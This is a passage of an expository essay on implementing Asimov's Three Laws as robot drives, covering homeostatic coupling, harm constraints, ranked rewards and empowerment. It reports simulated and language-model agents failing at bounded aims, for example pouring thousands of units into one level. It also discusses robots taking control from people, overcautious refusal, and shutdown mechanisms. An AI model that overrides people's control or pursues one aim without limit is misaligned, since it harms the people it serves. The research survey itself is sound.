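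A robot that knows about someone's need may not respond to it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this in a simulation of two agents, inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless the agent gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The simulation resets if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

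In some runs the possessor could observe its partner's energy, but its drive depended only on its own. It hardly ever shared. In others, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The drive is about 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3.00 for one with low energy. Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the possessor eats, its own energy stays high, but the combined drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or about 1.55. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, but the expected combined drive is only about 0.37, so sharing is better. Without the added term, the possessor's drive is 0.05 if it eats and an expected 0.35 if it shares, so it eats regardless of what it knows about its partner.

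Possessors with the added term learned to share. Those that could see their partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that couldn't passed food far more often than necessary. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a run in which one agent fetches food for another that has become too weak to move. These are toy worlds, but the results support putting the First Law into the drives, because knowing about another's need didn't by itself motivate the agents to help. They leave open how heavily a person's need should count against the robot's own, which is a question of how to rank the drives.

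The possessor doesn't need direct access to its partner's internal state. In another set of runs, each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from its energy level. The possessor learned to infer its own energy level from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. This depends on both agents having the same formula. A robot with an overheated motor doesn't wince like a person in pain, so a household robot would need a separate detector for human faces and cries.

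Asada's route from artificial pain to the First Law has a similar difficulty. A robot that sees a person in a painful situation would recall its own pain in a similar situation and act to relieve the person's pain. Asada suggests that this could be a solution to the First Law, but calls the moral behavior "a story of fantasy" for now. Even if it worked, a robot that saw a child reach for a cup of hot tea would have little pain of its own to recall, because a metal gripper can hold the cup without damage.

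A robot that detects harm through distress also misses any harm that people don't express. Carbon monoxide can poison someone in their sleep, and a person who is choking may be unable to cry out. Unhealthy meals harm people over years without distressing them as they eat. If the robot throws away a winning lottery ticket, the owner may show no distress for weeks. Psychological harm sometimes shows in a face, but people hide it or feel it only later. Distress can also be a false alarm, as when a child screams during a vaccination even though the nurse is doing the right thing.

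Contact force can be measured much more precisely, and research on it refers directly to Asimov. In *Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*, Sami Haddadin bases safety measures such as collision detection, reflexes and new kinds of joints on an assessment of injuries. *On making robots understand safety* (2012), by Haddadin and colleagues, argues that engineers must define injury and understand how it occurs before they can say what safe behavior is.

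*Safe Robots* (2007), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes crash tests of this kind. Engineers ran robots weighing between 15 and 2,500 kg into a mechanical model of a human head at various speeds. Heavier robots were more dangerous only up to a certain weight, beyond which the potential injury depended on speed alone. The engineers also concluded that the Head Injury Criterion, a measure of injury from impacts, is unsuitable for robots. No robot exceeded its critical thresholds, and it covers only the moment of impact, while a robot that pins someone against a wall can injure them after that.

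For the First Law, the result about mass means that a designer can't make a heavy robot safe just by trimming its weight; the robot also has to move slowly near people. A drive that responds only to measured force acts too late, because the robot has already hit someone by the time it measures any. The limit must also come from data on human injury, because Kuehn and Haddadin's pain classes rate the risk to the robot, and a sturdy arm could break a finger without feeling any "pain". A collision may endanger the person, the robot and nearby objects in different ways, so in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues treat the choice of reflex as a decision the robot has to make.

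The robot can sense only contact with its own body. If it leaves a pan of hot oil at the edge of a counter and the pan falls on someone, its force sensors register nothing.

A drive based on the distance between a person and a hazard would cover the case of the pan. The designer could give the robot a list of hazards, such as stoves, knives and open stairs, and make the drive grow when a small child comes within a meter of one. The robot could then act before anyone gets hurt. But it must recognize people, tell children from adults and identify every hazard on the list before it has learned anything. It will miss any danger the designer forgot, and if it treats adults like children, it will try to keep the cook away from the stove.

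### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to define harm itself for a computer program that plans its actions. One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another is a software agent that frees disk space by deleting someone's irreplaceable files. A cry detector or a force sensor would have missed both mistakes as they happened.

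"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" proposes two kinds of constraint. Under *dont-disturb*(C), if the condition C is true before the plan begins, it must still be true after every action in the plan. The weaker *restore*(C) requires C to be true only at the end, as when an agent closes the drawers it has opened. A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides a direct order, so the agent should refuse to delete valuable files. A direct order overrides *restore*, so the agent may leave a drawer open if the task requires it.

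Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every constraint. Suppose C states that every file either still exists or has a backup on tape. The planner is considering deleting a paper that has no backup, which would make C false. It has four possible responses:

1. It can dismiss the problem if the effect was already present. This fails because the paper still exists.
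2. It can prevent the circumstances in which the action does harm. This fails too, because deleting a file always removes it.
3. It can add a step that makes the action harmless, in this case copying the paper to tape first.
4. Otherwise it must reject the action and look for another plan.

The check takes little computation, but it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. A kitchen with a toddler meets none of these conditions. Weld and Etzioni knew this and described their paper as a call to arms, not the right way to formalize the law.

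They also objected to agents that react without planning, and the objection applies to some extent to innate drives. Engineers would have to make such an agent safe for every goal it might pursue, then redo the work for every user with a different idea of harm. A learning robot with an aversion to cries handles the first problem fairly well, since the aversion applies whatever the robot is doing, but it doesn't account for users' different ideas of harm. A family concerned about its privacy and one concerned about its carpets would need robots with different valences, or a robot that learns its concept of harm from them.

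### Why the inaction clause needs a forecast

A *dont-disturb* constraint covers only what the agent itself makes worse. If someone is already lying injured on the floor when the robot arrives, the robot satisfies the constraint by vacuuming around them, which the inaction clause forbids.

A reflex can't fill the gap, because it responds to a signal that is already there. When a toddler walks toward an open staircase, nobody is crying and nothing is touching the child. The reason to act is a fall that hasn't happened, and that the robot might prevent. If H stands for the harm the robot expects, the benefit of an action a is

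benefit(a) = H(do nothing) − H(a)

The robot should step in when some action has a benefit above zero. To calculate that benefit, it has to predict where the toddler will go, whether the parent will get there first, and whether its own lunge would startle the child into falling. Someone must also decide how far ahead it should look, since a fall takes seconds and the harm from smoking takes decades. "Do nothing" needs a definition too, because for a robot carrying hot oil, it could mean freezing on the spot or continuing to walk.

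A designer can make some of these predictions in advance. The reflex-like rule "block any small child within a meter of open stairs" works only because the designer foresaw the fall. Rules like this don't help with dangers that nobody foresaw.

The robot could also learn to predict harm. Yoshida and Man's possessor did something like this when it learned not to withhold food, which was a harmful omission. But it learned in a simulation that restarted whenever one of the agents went without food for too long. A robot that learned about the danger of staircases in the same way would need to see children fall down them.

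Weld and Etzioni considered adding the inaction clause to their planner under the name "vigilance". Each constraint would specify whose actions it covers, so the agent could guard against its own mistakes, a particular user's, or everyone's. They saw three problems. The agent doesn't know what people are trying to do, so it might tidy away things they are still using. Users would probably find vigilance extremely annoying. And an agent that can't see everything might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

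### A design that nobody has built

A robot with all three laws as innate drives would need something like the following. The numbers are only examples.

| Law | Quantity | Sensor | Set value or valence | What the robot must recognize at the start | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Battery charge | Voltage sensor | 80% | Nothing outside its body | Theft |
| Third | Motor temperature | Thermometer | 40 °C | Nothing outside its body | Heat it hasn't touched yet |
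| Third | Strain | Motor current, pressure on skin | Below the pain threshold | Nothing outside its body | A fall about to happen |
| Third | Damage | Pulses from the skin | No silent sensors | Nothing outside its body | Damage where there is no skin |
| Second | Orders carried out | Microphone, camera | +10 each | Orders, speakers, completion | Wishes nobody states |
| Second | Approval | Microphone, camera | +10 each time | Smiles, tone of voice | Orders that annoy someone |
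| First | Distress | Microphone, camera | −100 per cry | Cries, pained faces | Silent, delayed and financial harm |
| First | Contact force | Force sensors | Below the injury limit | Whether it is touching a person | Harm without contact |
| First | Distance from a hazard | Camera | At least 1 m | People and each hazard | Hazards not on the list |
| First (inaction) | Expected harm if it does nothing | A forecast from all its sensors | Zero | People, hazards and likely events | Whatever it can't predict |

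Nobody appears to have built a robot with all three laws as innate drives and then let it develop, but researchers have built some of the parts separately. Some physical robots have pain reflexes for self-protection. Yoshida and Man's agents combine care for themselves with care for another, but they exist only in simulation and are given no orders to obey.

*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot close in structure to one with the laws as drives, but none of its built-in needs concerns harm to people or obedience. The robot, Reachy, needs food, drink and play, and has a set value for each. It expresses its most urgent need with a two-syllable babble, and a person learns by trial and error whether to offer it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear.

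Researchers who adopt Asimov's laws in full may use them as text. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes among its constitutions for robots the Three Laws and a version that adds Asimov's later Zeroth Law, which puts humanity as a whole above any individual.

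## Giving the three drives an order of priority

The three drives will often push a robot toward different actions, so the designer has to decide how to combine them. Asimov built the plot of "Runaround" on this problem.

### Speedy's circle

In Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell retells a story about Speedy, a robot on Mercury. Two engineers need selenium, and one of them casually tells Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. When a toxic gas near the pool threatens to destroy the robot, it retreats. When the threat recedes, it turns back to follow the order, and it ends up running around the pool in a huge circle.

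A simple model reproduces this. Let d be Speedy's distance from the pool. The order pulls the robot in with a constant strength c. The danger pushes it out with a strength that is k at the pool and fades with distance:

push = k × e^(−d/L)

L sets how quickly the push fades. The two forces balance at

d = L × ln(k/c)

With k = 5, L = 10 m and a weak order of c = 1, the balance point is 16.1 m from the pool. The push is stronger than the pull inside that distance and weaker beyond it, so Speedy always returns to it. Nothing fixes Speedy's position around the pool, so it can circle. A firmer order of c = 4 brings it to 2.2 m, which is still too far away to collect anything. If c is above 5, there is no balance point and Speedy goes all the way in.

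The engineers first try adding danger with an acid that could destroy the robot. In the model, doubling k to 10 while c stays at 1 only moves the balance point out to 23.0 m, and in the story Speedy also just settles on a new route. The First Law breaks the deadlock when one of the engineers walks out into the deadly heat, because the need to save him outweighs both of the other potentials.

The laws as worded required Speedy to fetch the selenium even if the gas destroyed the robot. But the potentials in its brain add up, so a strengthened lower law can match a weakly triggered higher one.

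### Four ways to combine drives

Suppose a household robot can stand still, with a 0.0009 risk of harming someone, or carry out orders worth 1 point each at a higher risk. Its decision depends on how the designer combined the drives:

| Method | One order, risk 0.0010 | One order, risk 0.005 | Three orders, risk 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight of 100 on harm | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
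| Lexicographic ordering | Stands still | Stands still | Stands still |
| Threshold at 0.01 | Obeys | Obeys | Stands still |
| Layered control, triggered at 0.01 | Obeys | Obeys | Backs off |

Designers face the same choice when they rank the rules in an ethical layer, as in experiments with small humanoid Nao robots, or when they combine several kinds of empowerment.

The traditional method is a weighted sum. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to safe AI, illustrates it by writing Asimov's laws as one objective with three weighted terms. In the table, harm has a weight of 100, so a risk of 0.005 subtracts 0.5 points. The robot gets 1 point for following the order, so it obeys. A weight of 1,000 would raise the penalty to 5 points and make the robot refuse, but it would obey if given six orders at once. If each additional order adds the same value,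 enough orders can outweigh any harm.

A large enough weight on avoiding harm can sometimes imitate a strict ranking. Suppose any two options either tie in risk or differ by at least 0.0001, and the available orders are never worth more than 1 point in total. Any weight above 10,000 then puts avoiding harm first. Neither condition is certain to hold in a real household. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) also opens with the Three Laws as its example, and argues that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward that never encourages the agent to put a less important aim first.

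Lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. It matches the wording of Asimov's laws, but it can make a robot useless. The robot would always choose a risk of 0.0009 over one of 0.0010, even if the difference were only sensor noise. The Second Law would affect its choice only when the First Law risks were exactly equal. Estimated risks almost never are, so the Second Law would hardly ever count, and the Third even less. The inaction clause would also keep the robot busy with unhelpful actions, such as following someone up and down the stairs, because it could always lower that person's risk a little.

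With a threshold, all risks below 0.01 count as equal, so orders matter again. The robot accepts a risk of 0.005, as it does with the weighted sum. Unlike with the weighted sum, no number of orders can justify a risk of 0.02 as long as a safer option exists. Below the threshold, the robot is indifferent to risk, so it would choose a route with a risk of 0.009 over one with 0.001 to deliver the tea slightly hotter. Small risks also accumulate. If the robot runs 100 errands at a risk of 0.009 each, and the risks are independent, the chance that it harms someone is about 60%.

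In layered control, each law has its own behavior, which reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors, and an active higher behavior suppresses the ones below it. If a child comes too close, the "back off" behavior takes control of the wheels from the "carry the tea" behavior. This is fast and requires no comparison of options, but a threshold still determines when the higher behavior takes over. Suppression also rules out compromises, because a suppressed behavior has no influence on the robot's path. A robot that ranks whole actions might find a path around the child that also gets the tea to the table.

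A layered robot can also repeat Speedy's mistake. When the danger reaches the trigger level, the robot backs off. The trigger then switches off, the order takes over, and the robot returns. Engineers often prevent rapid switching by setting different levels for turning on and turning off, but here that would only make the loop wider. To get out of the loop, the robot has to notice that it has already tried this and report that it can't carry out the order.

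### Learning with ranked rewards

A learning robot must also account for the ranking when it estimates the long-term value of its actions. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the robot keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is its estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. A robot with three ranked laws needs three such numbers: Q₁ for avoiding harm, Q₂ for obedience and Q₃ for self-protection.

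*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula for the version with thresholds. It caps each value at a threshold τᵢ:

Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a))

The robot keeps the actions with the highest capped Q₁, then the best of those by capped Q₂, and so on. If Q₁ is the risk of harm with a minus sign and τ₁ is −0.01, the values −0.0009 and −0.0010 both become −0.01 and tie. A value of −0.02 stays as it is, so the robot rejects that action. The method draws on work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári from 1998. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) summarizes a related ordering that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021. In that ordering, the agent puts its safety aims first until they reach their thresholds, and only then maximizes its performance aims, which have no threshold.

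Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance instead, which they also write as τ. It measures how far an action may fall short of the best one available. Their basic algorithm chooses an action like this:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it picks any action at random, in order to explore.
2. Otherwise it finds the highest Q₁ and discards every action that falls short of it by more than τ.
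3. It does the same with Q₂ among the remaining actions, then with Q₃.
4. It picks at random from whatever is left.

The two designs behave differently in an emergency. Suppose a kitchen is on fire and the robot's best options carry risks of 0.300 and 0.305. An absolute threshold of 0.01 treats risks as equal only when they fall below 0.01, so the robot takes the safer option. If the design instead uses a tolerance of 0.01, the two options tie because their risks differ by only 0.005, and a human's order can decide between them.

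After each action, the algorithm corrects its estimates:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Qᵢ(s, a) + α × (Rᵢ + γᵢ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′))

Here Rᵢ is the reward just received under law i, α is the learning rate, γᵢ is the discount factor, and s′ is the new situation. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′, but Skalse and colleagues take it only over the actions that remain after the comparison on the higher laws. Without this restriction, the robot's value estimates would include future rewards for orders that the First Law will stop it from carrying out.

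Skalse and colleagues proved that the algorithm eventually learns the correct ranked behavior, but the conditions are demanding for a household robot. The robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often, including the harmful ones. The researchers state that their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning. The tolerance must also be smaller than any difference in value between two actions, and the designer generally can't know those differences in advance. A tolerance that small makes the ordering nearly strict again.

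For larger tolerances, they proved a weaker result, that the eventual loss on each of the first two laws is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because small losses of safety at each step can add up. The result doesn't extend to a third reward, so it doesn't limit the loss on self-protection.

Skalse and colleagues also tested several versions of their method in simulations with a reward for performance and a penalty for unsafe behavior, giving priority to minimizing the penalty. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a large grid to a goal without entering unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The version based on Q-learning was the safest of all the algorithms but, like the robot that never works, earned no reward. Two other versions, which adjust the agent's behavior directly, were less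 safe but earned the most reward.

In another simulation, a car had to get through a busy intersection. The agent received 10 points for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. All the algorithms, including those from other researchers, collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent improves on its second aim when the first is too difficult. In a robot with the Three Laws, this kind of failure would be alarming, because a robot that couldn't learn to avoid hurting people would keep getting better at following orders.

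In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier methods for ranked aims as heuristics without guarantees, some of which never reach the goal. They say this is because the Bellman equation doesn't apply. This equation lets a robot calculate the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of the situation that follows, without remembering how it got there. But with a threshold on total risk, the best action can depend on the risk already taken. If a robot may take a total risk of 0.01 per errand and has used up 0.009 in the hallway, it should be very careful in the kitchen, but its estimates for the kitchen are the same however it arrived. Tercan and Prabhu propose practical fixes and a new algorithm that they say could solve the problem.

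### Aims that can be satisfied

Another approach is to design the lower drives so that they can be fully satisfied. If obedience is a drive based on the number of outstanding orders, a robot with no orders left has no reason to take risks. *Interoceptive machine framework* offers a softer version, in which each variable has a preferred range instead of a single set value and the penalty grows gradually outside that range.

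Some aims have no upper limit, such as the number of useful jobs done. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for these, so that each further unit is worth less than the last. He also proposes treating many safety aims as soft constraints. The robot may trade off small deviations from these aims, but the weight on a deviation grows steeply with its size, and no amount of performance should outweigh a large one.

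This suits self-protection well and obedience fairly well. It suits harm less well, because a robot can't do too little harm, and a penalty that rises steeply for large harms is nearly flat close to zero. With a weight of 100 and a squared penalty, a harm of 0.005 costs 0.0025 points instead of 0.5, so the robot would accept it more readily than before. Squaring can also make obedience more urgent than the designer intended. If the drive is the square of the number of outstanding orders, completing a single outstanding order reduces it by 1, but completing one of ten reduces it by 19, so a family that gives ten orders at once would make the robot more reckless.

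Pihlakas tested whether agents can learn bounded aims at all. His simulated agents lived on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with food, and in some tasks also drink or dangers. He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps per trial, over 100 trials, then tested them on new layouts. He also tried the language model GPT-4o-mini, but only once per task for cost reasons. For comparison, he included an agent that acts at random and one that follows handwritten rules. These are some of the average scores, with the best of three versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network:

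| Task | Random | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat and avoid dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Eat and avoid moving predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Keep food level within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink levels within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

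DQN learned to eat and to avoid danger almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance when it also had to stop eating at the right time. The other two learning algorithms did no better. The handwritten rules show that the task is possible, so the difficulty lies in learning it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents did learn it, perhaps partly because they were rewarded for each drop in drive and so got feedback at every step on whether they were getting closer to the target level. Pihlakas's environment instead penalizes the agent whenever the level is out of range.

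*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models the numbers directly. At each step, the model was given a level and its target value and chose how much to add. A random change between −5 and +3 then shifted the level. The model received a point for every unit it added, but lost 10 points for each unit of the gap between the level and the target if that gap was more than 10 units. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 steps, and both mostly kept the level near its target.

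With two independent levels, some runs went badly wrong, often after many sensible steps. In one, GPT-4o mini kept level A close to its target of 100 but added more and more to level B, up to 325 units in a single step. By the end, B was almost 11,000 above its target. The model was then earning a few hundred points at a time for adding units and losing about 110,000 for the gap, and both figures were in its prompt.

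Diminishing returns didn't prevent this sort of behavior either. In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward was logarithmic, so ten more units were worth about 8.7 points at a total of 110 but only 1 point at 1,000. There was also a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the two helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

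These are two small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also selected runs to illustrate types of failure and didn't report how common each was. The models got their bounded aims only from a prompt, which is quite different from having a drive built in. Still, the contrast between one aim and two is a warning for anyone who plans to build in three. A designer should test the drives together and for a long time, because each may work well alone.

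### Choosing the numbers

With any of these methods, the designer must still decide how much risk is acceptable. A threshold makes that decision explicit. A weighted sum makes it less obvious. If harm has a weight of 100 and obeying an order has a value of 1, the robot accepts a risk of up to 0.01 per order. A strict ordering sets the acceptable extra risk at zero, and layered control sets the acceptable risk implicitly through its trigger condition.

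The robot can't learn this number from experience, which can at most teach it how risky an action is. The manufacturer, a regulator or the owner has to choose it, and each has a different stake in the result. The owner benefits when the robot carries out orders, while a visiting toddler bears part of the risk and gets nothing in return. A manufacturer sees the total across all its robots. If a million robots each run ten errands a day, with a one-in-a-million risk of harming someone on each errand, they will harm about ten people a day.

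A very low threshold can also put people at risk, because they may do the jobs that the robot refuses. If it won't carry a pot of boiling water, an elderly owner with unsteady hands may carry it instead. The owner may also disagree with the robot about which risks are worth taking. Sorell argues that an older person can reasonably prefer the danger of a fall to constant monitoring, and that a care robot should respect this within limits. A robot with a strict First Law would try to stop its owner from taking a steep walk. With a higher threshold it would let the owner go, but if the same threshold applies to the robot's own movements, it would take more risks with everyone else in the house. The designer therefore needs at least two thresholds, one for risks that people choose for themselves and a lower one for risks that the robot imposes on them.

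## Empowerment as a measurable substitute for the laws

The drives described so far need a separate proxy for each law, such as a cry as a sign of harm or a smile as a sign of obedience. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a single kind of measure, empowerment, for all three. A robot calculates it from a list of possible actions and a model that predicts what its own or a person's sensors will register afterwards. Salge and Polani wanted to capture the intuitions that make people agree with the laws, but didn't expect to reproduce the exact behavior the laws demand.

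Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the empowerment measure in 2005 because they saw that some very different drives had something in common. Keeping blood sugar steady, staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang all preserve or extend a creature's ability to affect its surroundings.

### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can reliably carry. Here the world takes the place of the line, with actions going in at one end and sensor readings coming out at the other. The formula is

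E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

where r is the current state of the world, A is the next action or sequence of actions, S is what the sensors register afterwards, and p(a) assigns a probability to each action. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the reading:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before you know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once you know it. The "max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that gives the highest result, so empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

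If each action has only one possible outcome, H(S | A) is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that the formula then reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves the same result for action sequences of any fixed length.

The classic illustration is a maze in which the agent can move one cell north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. If its sensors register only its position, the values are:

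| Where the robot is | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Anywhere, switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

Noise lowers empowerment. A robot that can only roll left or right has an empowerment of 1 bit if it always goes the way it chooses. If it goes the wrong way 10% of the time, the value drops to 0.53 bits. If it goes the wrong way half the time, the value is zero because its choice no longer affects where it ends up, even though it still reaches both places equally often.

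To act on this measure, the robot repeats a short procedure:

1. It lists the actions it could take now.
2. It predicts the state that each action would lead to.
3. It calculates the empowerment of each of those states.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or the highest average value if the outcome is uncertain.

A robot on open floor would therefore stay out of a corridor unless something else drew it in. Salge and Polani stress that the robot is driven to have options rather than to use them. It might stand at the edge of a cliff because being able to jump gives it one more option, but it wouldn't jump, because it would have fewer options after the fall. If its footing were unreliable, it would stay a little farther from the edge.

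### A form of empowerment for each law

Robot empowerment, which measures how much the robot's actions can influence its later sensor readings, substitutes for the Third Law. A dead battery, a jammed wheel and a fall into a pit all leave the robot with fewer distinguishable futures, so it avoids them without needing a separate drive for each. In earlier simulations by Polani and two colleagues, maximizing the same measure balanced a pendulum and kept a bicycle upright, though nobody had specified either as a goal.

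Human empowerment stands in for the First Law. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what that person's own sensors detect, and the robot chooses its actions to raise it. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, gives everyday examples. Opening a locked door for someone raises their empowerment, restraining them lowers it for a while, and a serious injury could remove it altogether. The robot would usually avoid pushing people, but it could push someone out of the way of a falling object.

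This form also covers part of the inaction clause. The robot compares what would happen to the person under each of its possible actions, including doing nothing, so doing nothing scores worse when the robot could remove a danger. Salge adds that such a robot wouldn't lock people up for their own protection, as the robots do in the film *I, Robot*, because confining people reduces their empowerment.

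Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses, and it covers some aspects of the Second Law. It is zero if the robot goes where nothing the person does can affect it. It rises if the robot stays within the person's influence, which Salge and Polani call "operational proximity", and rises further if the robot responds to the person consistently. The person could then learn which gestures produce which responses and use the gestures as a simple command language.

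Salge and Polani give two reasons to prefer the person's influence on the robot over the robot's influence on the person. First, the robot can make its own responses more reliable, whereas increasing its influence on the person would require the person to become more responsive to it. Second, control over something they share, such as the robot's position, is limited, so if one of them has full control, the other has none. Rewarding the robot for its influence on the person could therefore encourage it to take control away from the person.

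A robot can respond to a person consistently without obeying them. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the calculation doesn't depend on which of the robot's actions corresponds to which of the person's. A robot that always turns left when someone says "right" would score as well as one that always turns right.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved a closely related result about the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome. In one example, a person with two possible goals gets the intended one 90% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the outcomes and the person keeps acting as before, it is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A measure of this kind can give an obedient robot and a perverse one the same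 score, so a designer who wants the Second Law has to add something that represents what the order meant.

### Lasers, rings and a game companion

Most of the demonstrations are simulations that Salge and Polani describe as proofs of principle. In one, a laser beam bars a person's way but can't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, so a robot driven by human empowerment would do so. It has this incentive only while the person is close enough to the beam to walk through the gap. It also has an incentive not to stand right next to the person, where it would get in the way.

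In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it is within a fixed distance of a person. The person can then stop the robot by stepping toward it, or keep it running by stepping away. This influence produces a ring of higher transfer empowerment around the person, at the shutdown distance. In a variant, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then highest farther away, in the person's line of sight but outside the shutdown zone.

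Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues tested a similar combination in 2016 on a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion added up several forms of empowerment, looking two steps ahead. When two enemies threatened both it and the player, it first escaped death, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself. Asimov's order would have put the player first. But the player had more health and could survive a hit, so Salge and Polani argue that losing a life point to keep the companion may well have been in the player's interest.

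The companion did not follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it would have had few moves, when its own empowerment was its only drive. It entered once the researchers added transfer empowerment from companion to player, the direction Salge and Polani consider less suitable for robots.

Only one of the demonstrations used a physical robot, which Leu and colleagues built in 2013 to follow a person around a room with obstacles. The robot calculated an empowerment map of the room and used it to keep away from walls and a tight passage. But Leu and colleagues programmed the person-following directly, and the model of the room didn't include the person's behavior. The physical evidence therefore concerns only the substitute for the Third Law. The evidence for the other two substitutes comes from simulated worlds in which the robot is given the person's location and possible actions.

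### What the measure leaves out

To calculate a person's empowerment, a real robot would have to recognize the person and work out for itself what they can do and perceive. A robot that assumes everyone can climb stairs would overestimate the options of someone in a wheelchair. The choice of sensors also determines which differences between states count. If the model of a person includes only their position, the robot will protect their mobility but not their eyesight.

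The time horizon is the other big choice. A robot that looks a few steps ahead can stop someone from falling into a pit, but it can't recognize the value of restrictions, such as many environmental laws, that remove options now to preserve more of them later. A short horizon also leaves out what lies just beyond it, so two corridors with the same number of cells have the same empowerment even if one leads to a ballroom and the other to a closet. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes more generally that empowerment misses important non-local information about an agent's control.

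Looking farther ahead takes much more computation. With five actions, there are 25 two-step sequences but almost 10 million ten-step sequences. Robots can save time by sampling some sequences, or by using approximations that assume a simple form of noise. Salge and Polani expected such methods to improve, but in 2017 they still listed the amount of computation required among the main obstacles to using empowerment on practical robots.

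A robot driven only by its own empowerment also tends to avoid unpredictable people, because they make the results of its actions uncertain and so lower its empowerment. In one version of the dungeon game, the player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion. The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, so it stayed out of the line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced this problem by having the companion assume that the player would never kill it.

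In a home, the least predictable person may be a toddler, who also needs the most protection. A developmental robot would find nearly everyone unpredictable at first, because the empowerment calculation does not distinguish uncertainty caused by a poor model from real randomness. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot that learns about people this way would need well-organized socialization, much as animals and children do.

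Salge and Polani caution that empowerment isn't a complete ethics. Pain, for example, reduces a person's empowerment only if it limits what they can do. A robot could cause a painful burn that doesn't affect the person's ability to move or see, and the measure might not change. People also want some states that leave them few options, such as sleep. A sleeping person can't do much in the next few seconds, so a robot that looks only that far ahead could raise their empowerment by waking them. Salge, Glackin and Polani had already warned that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out a desired state that offers little empowerment.

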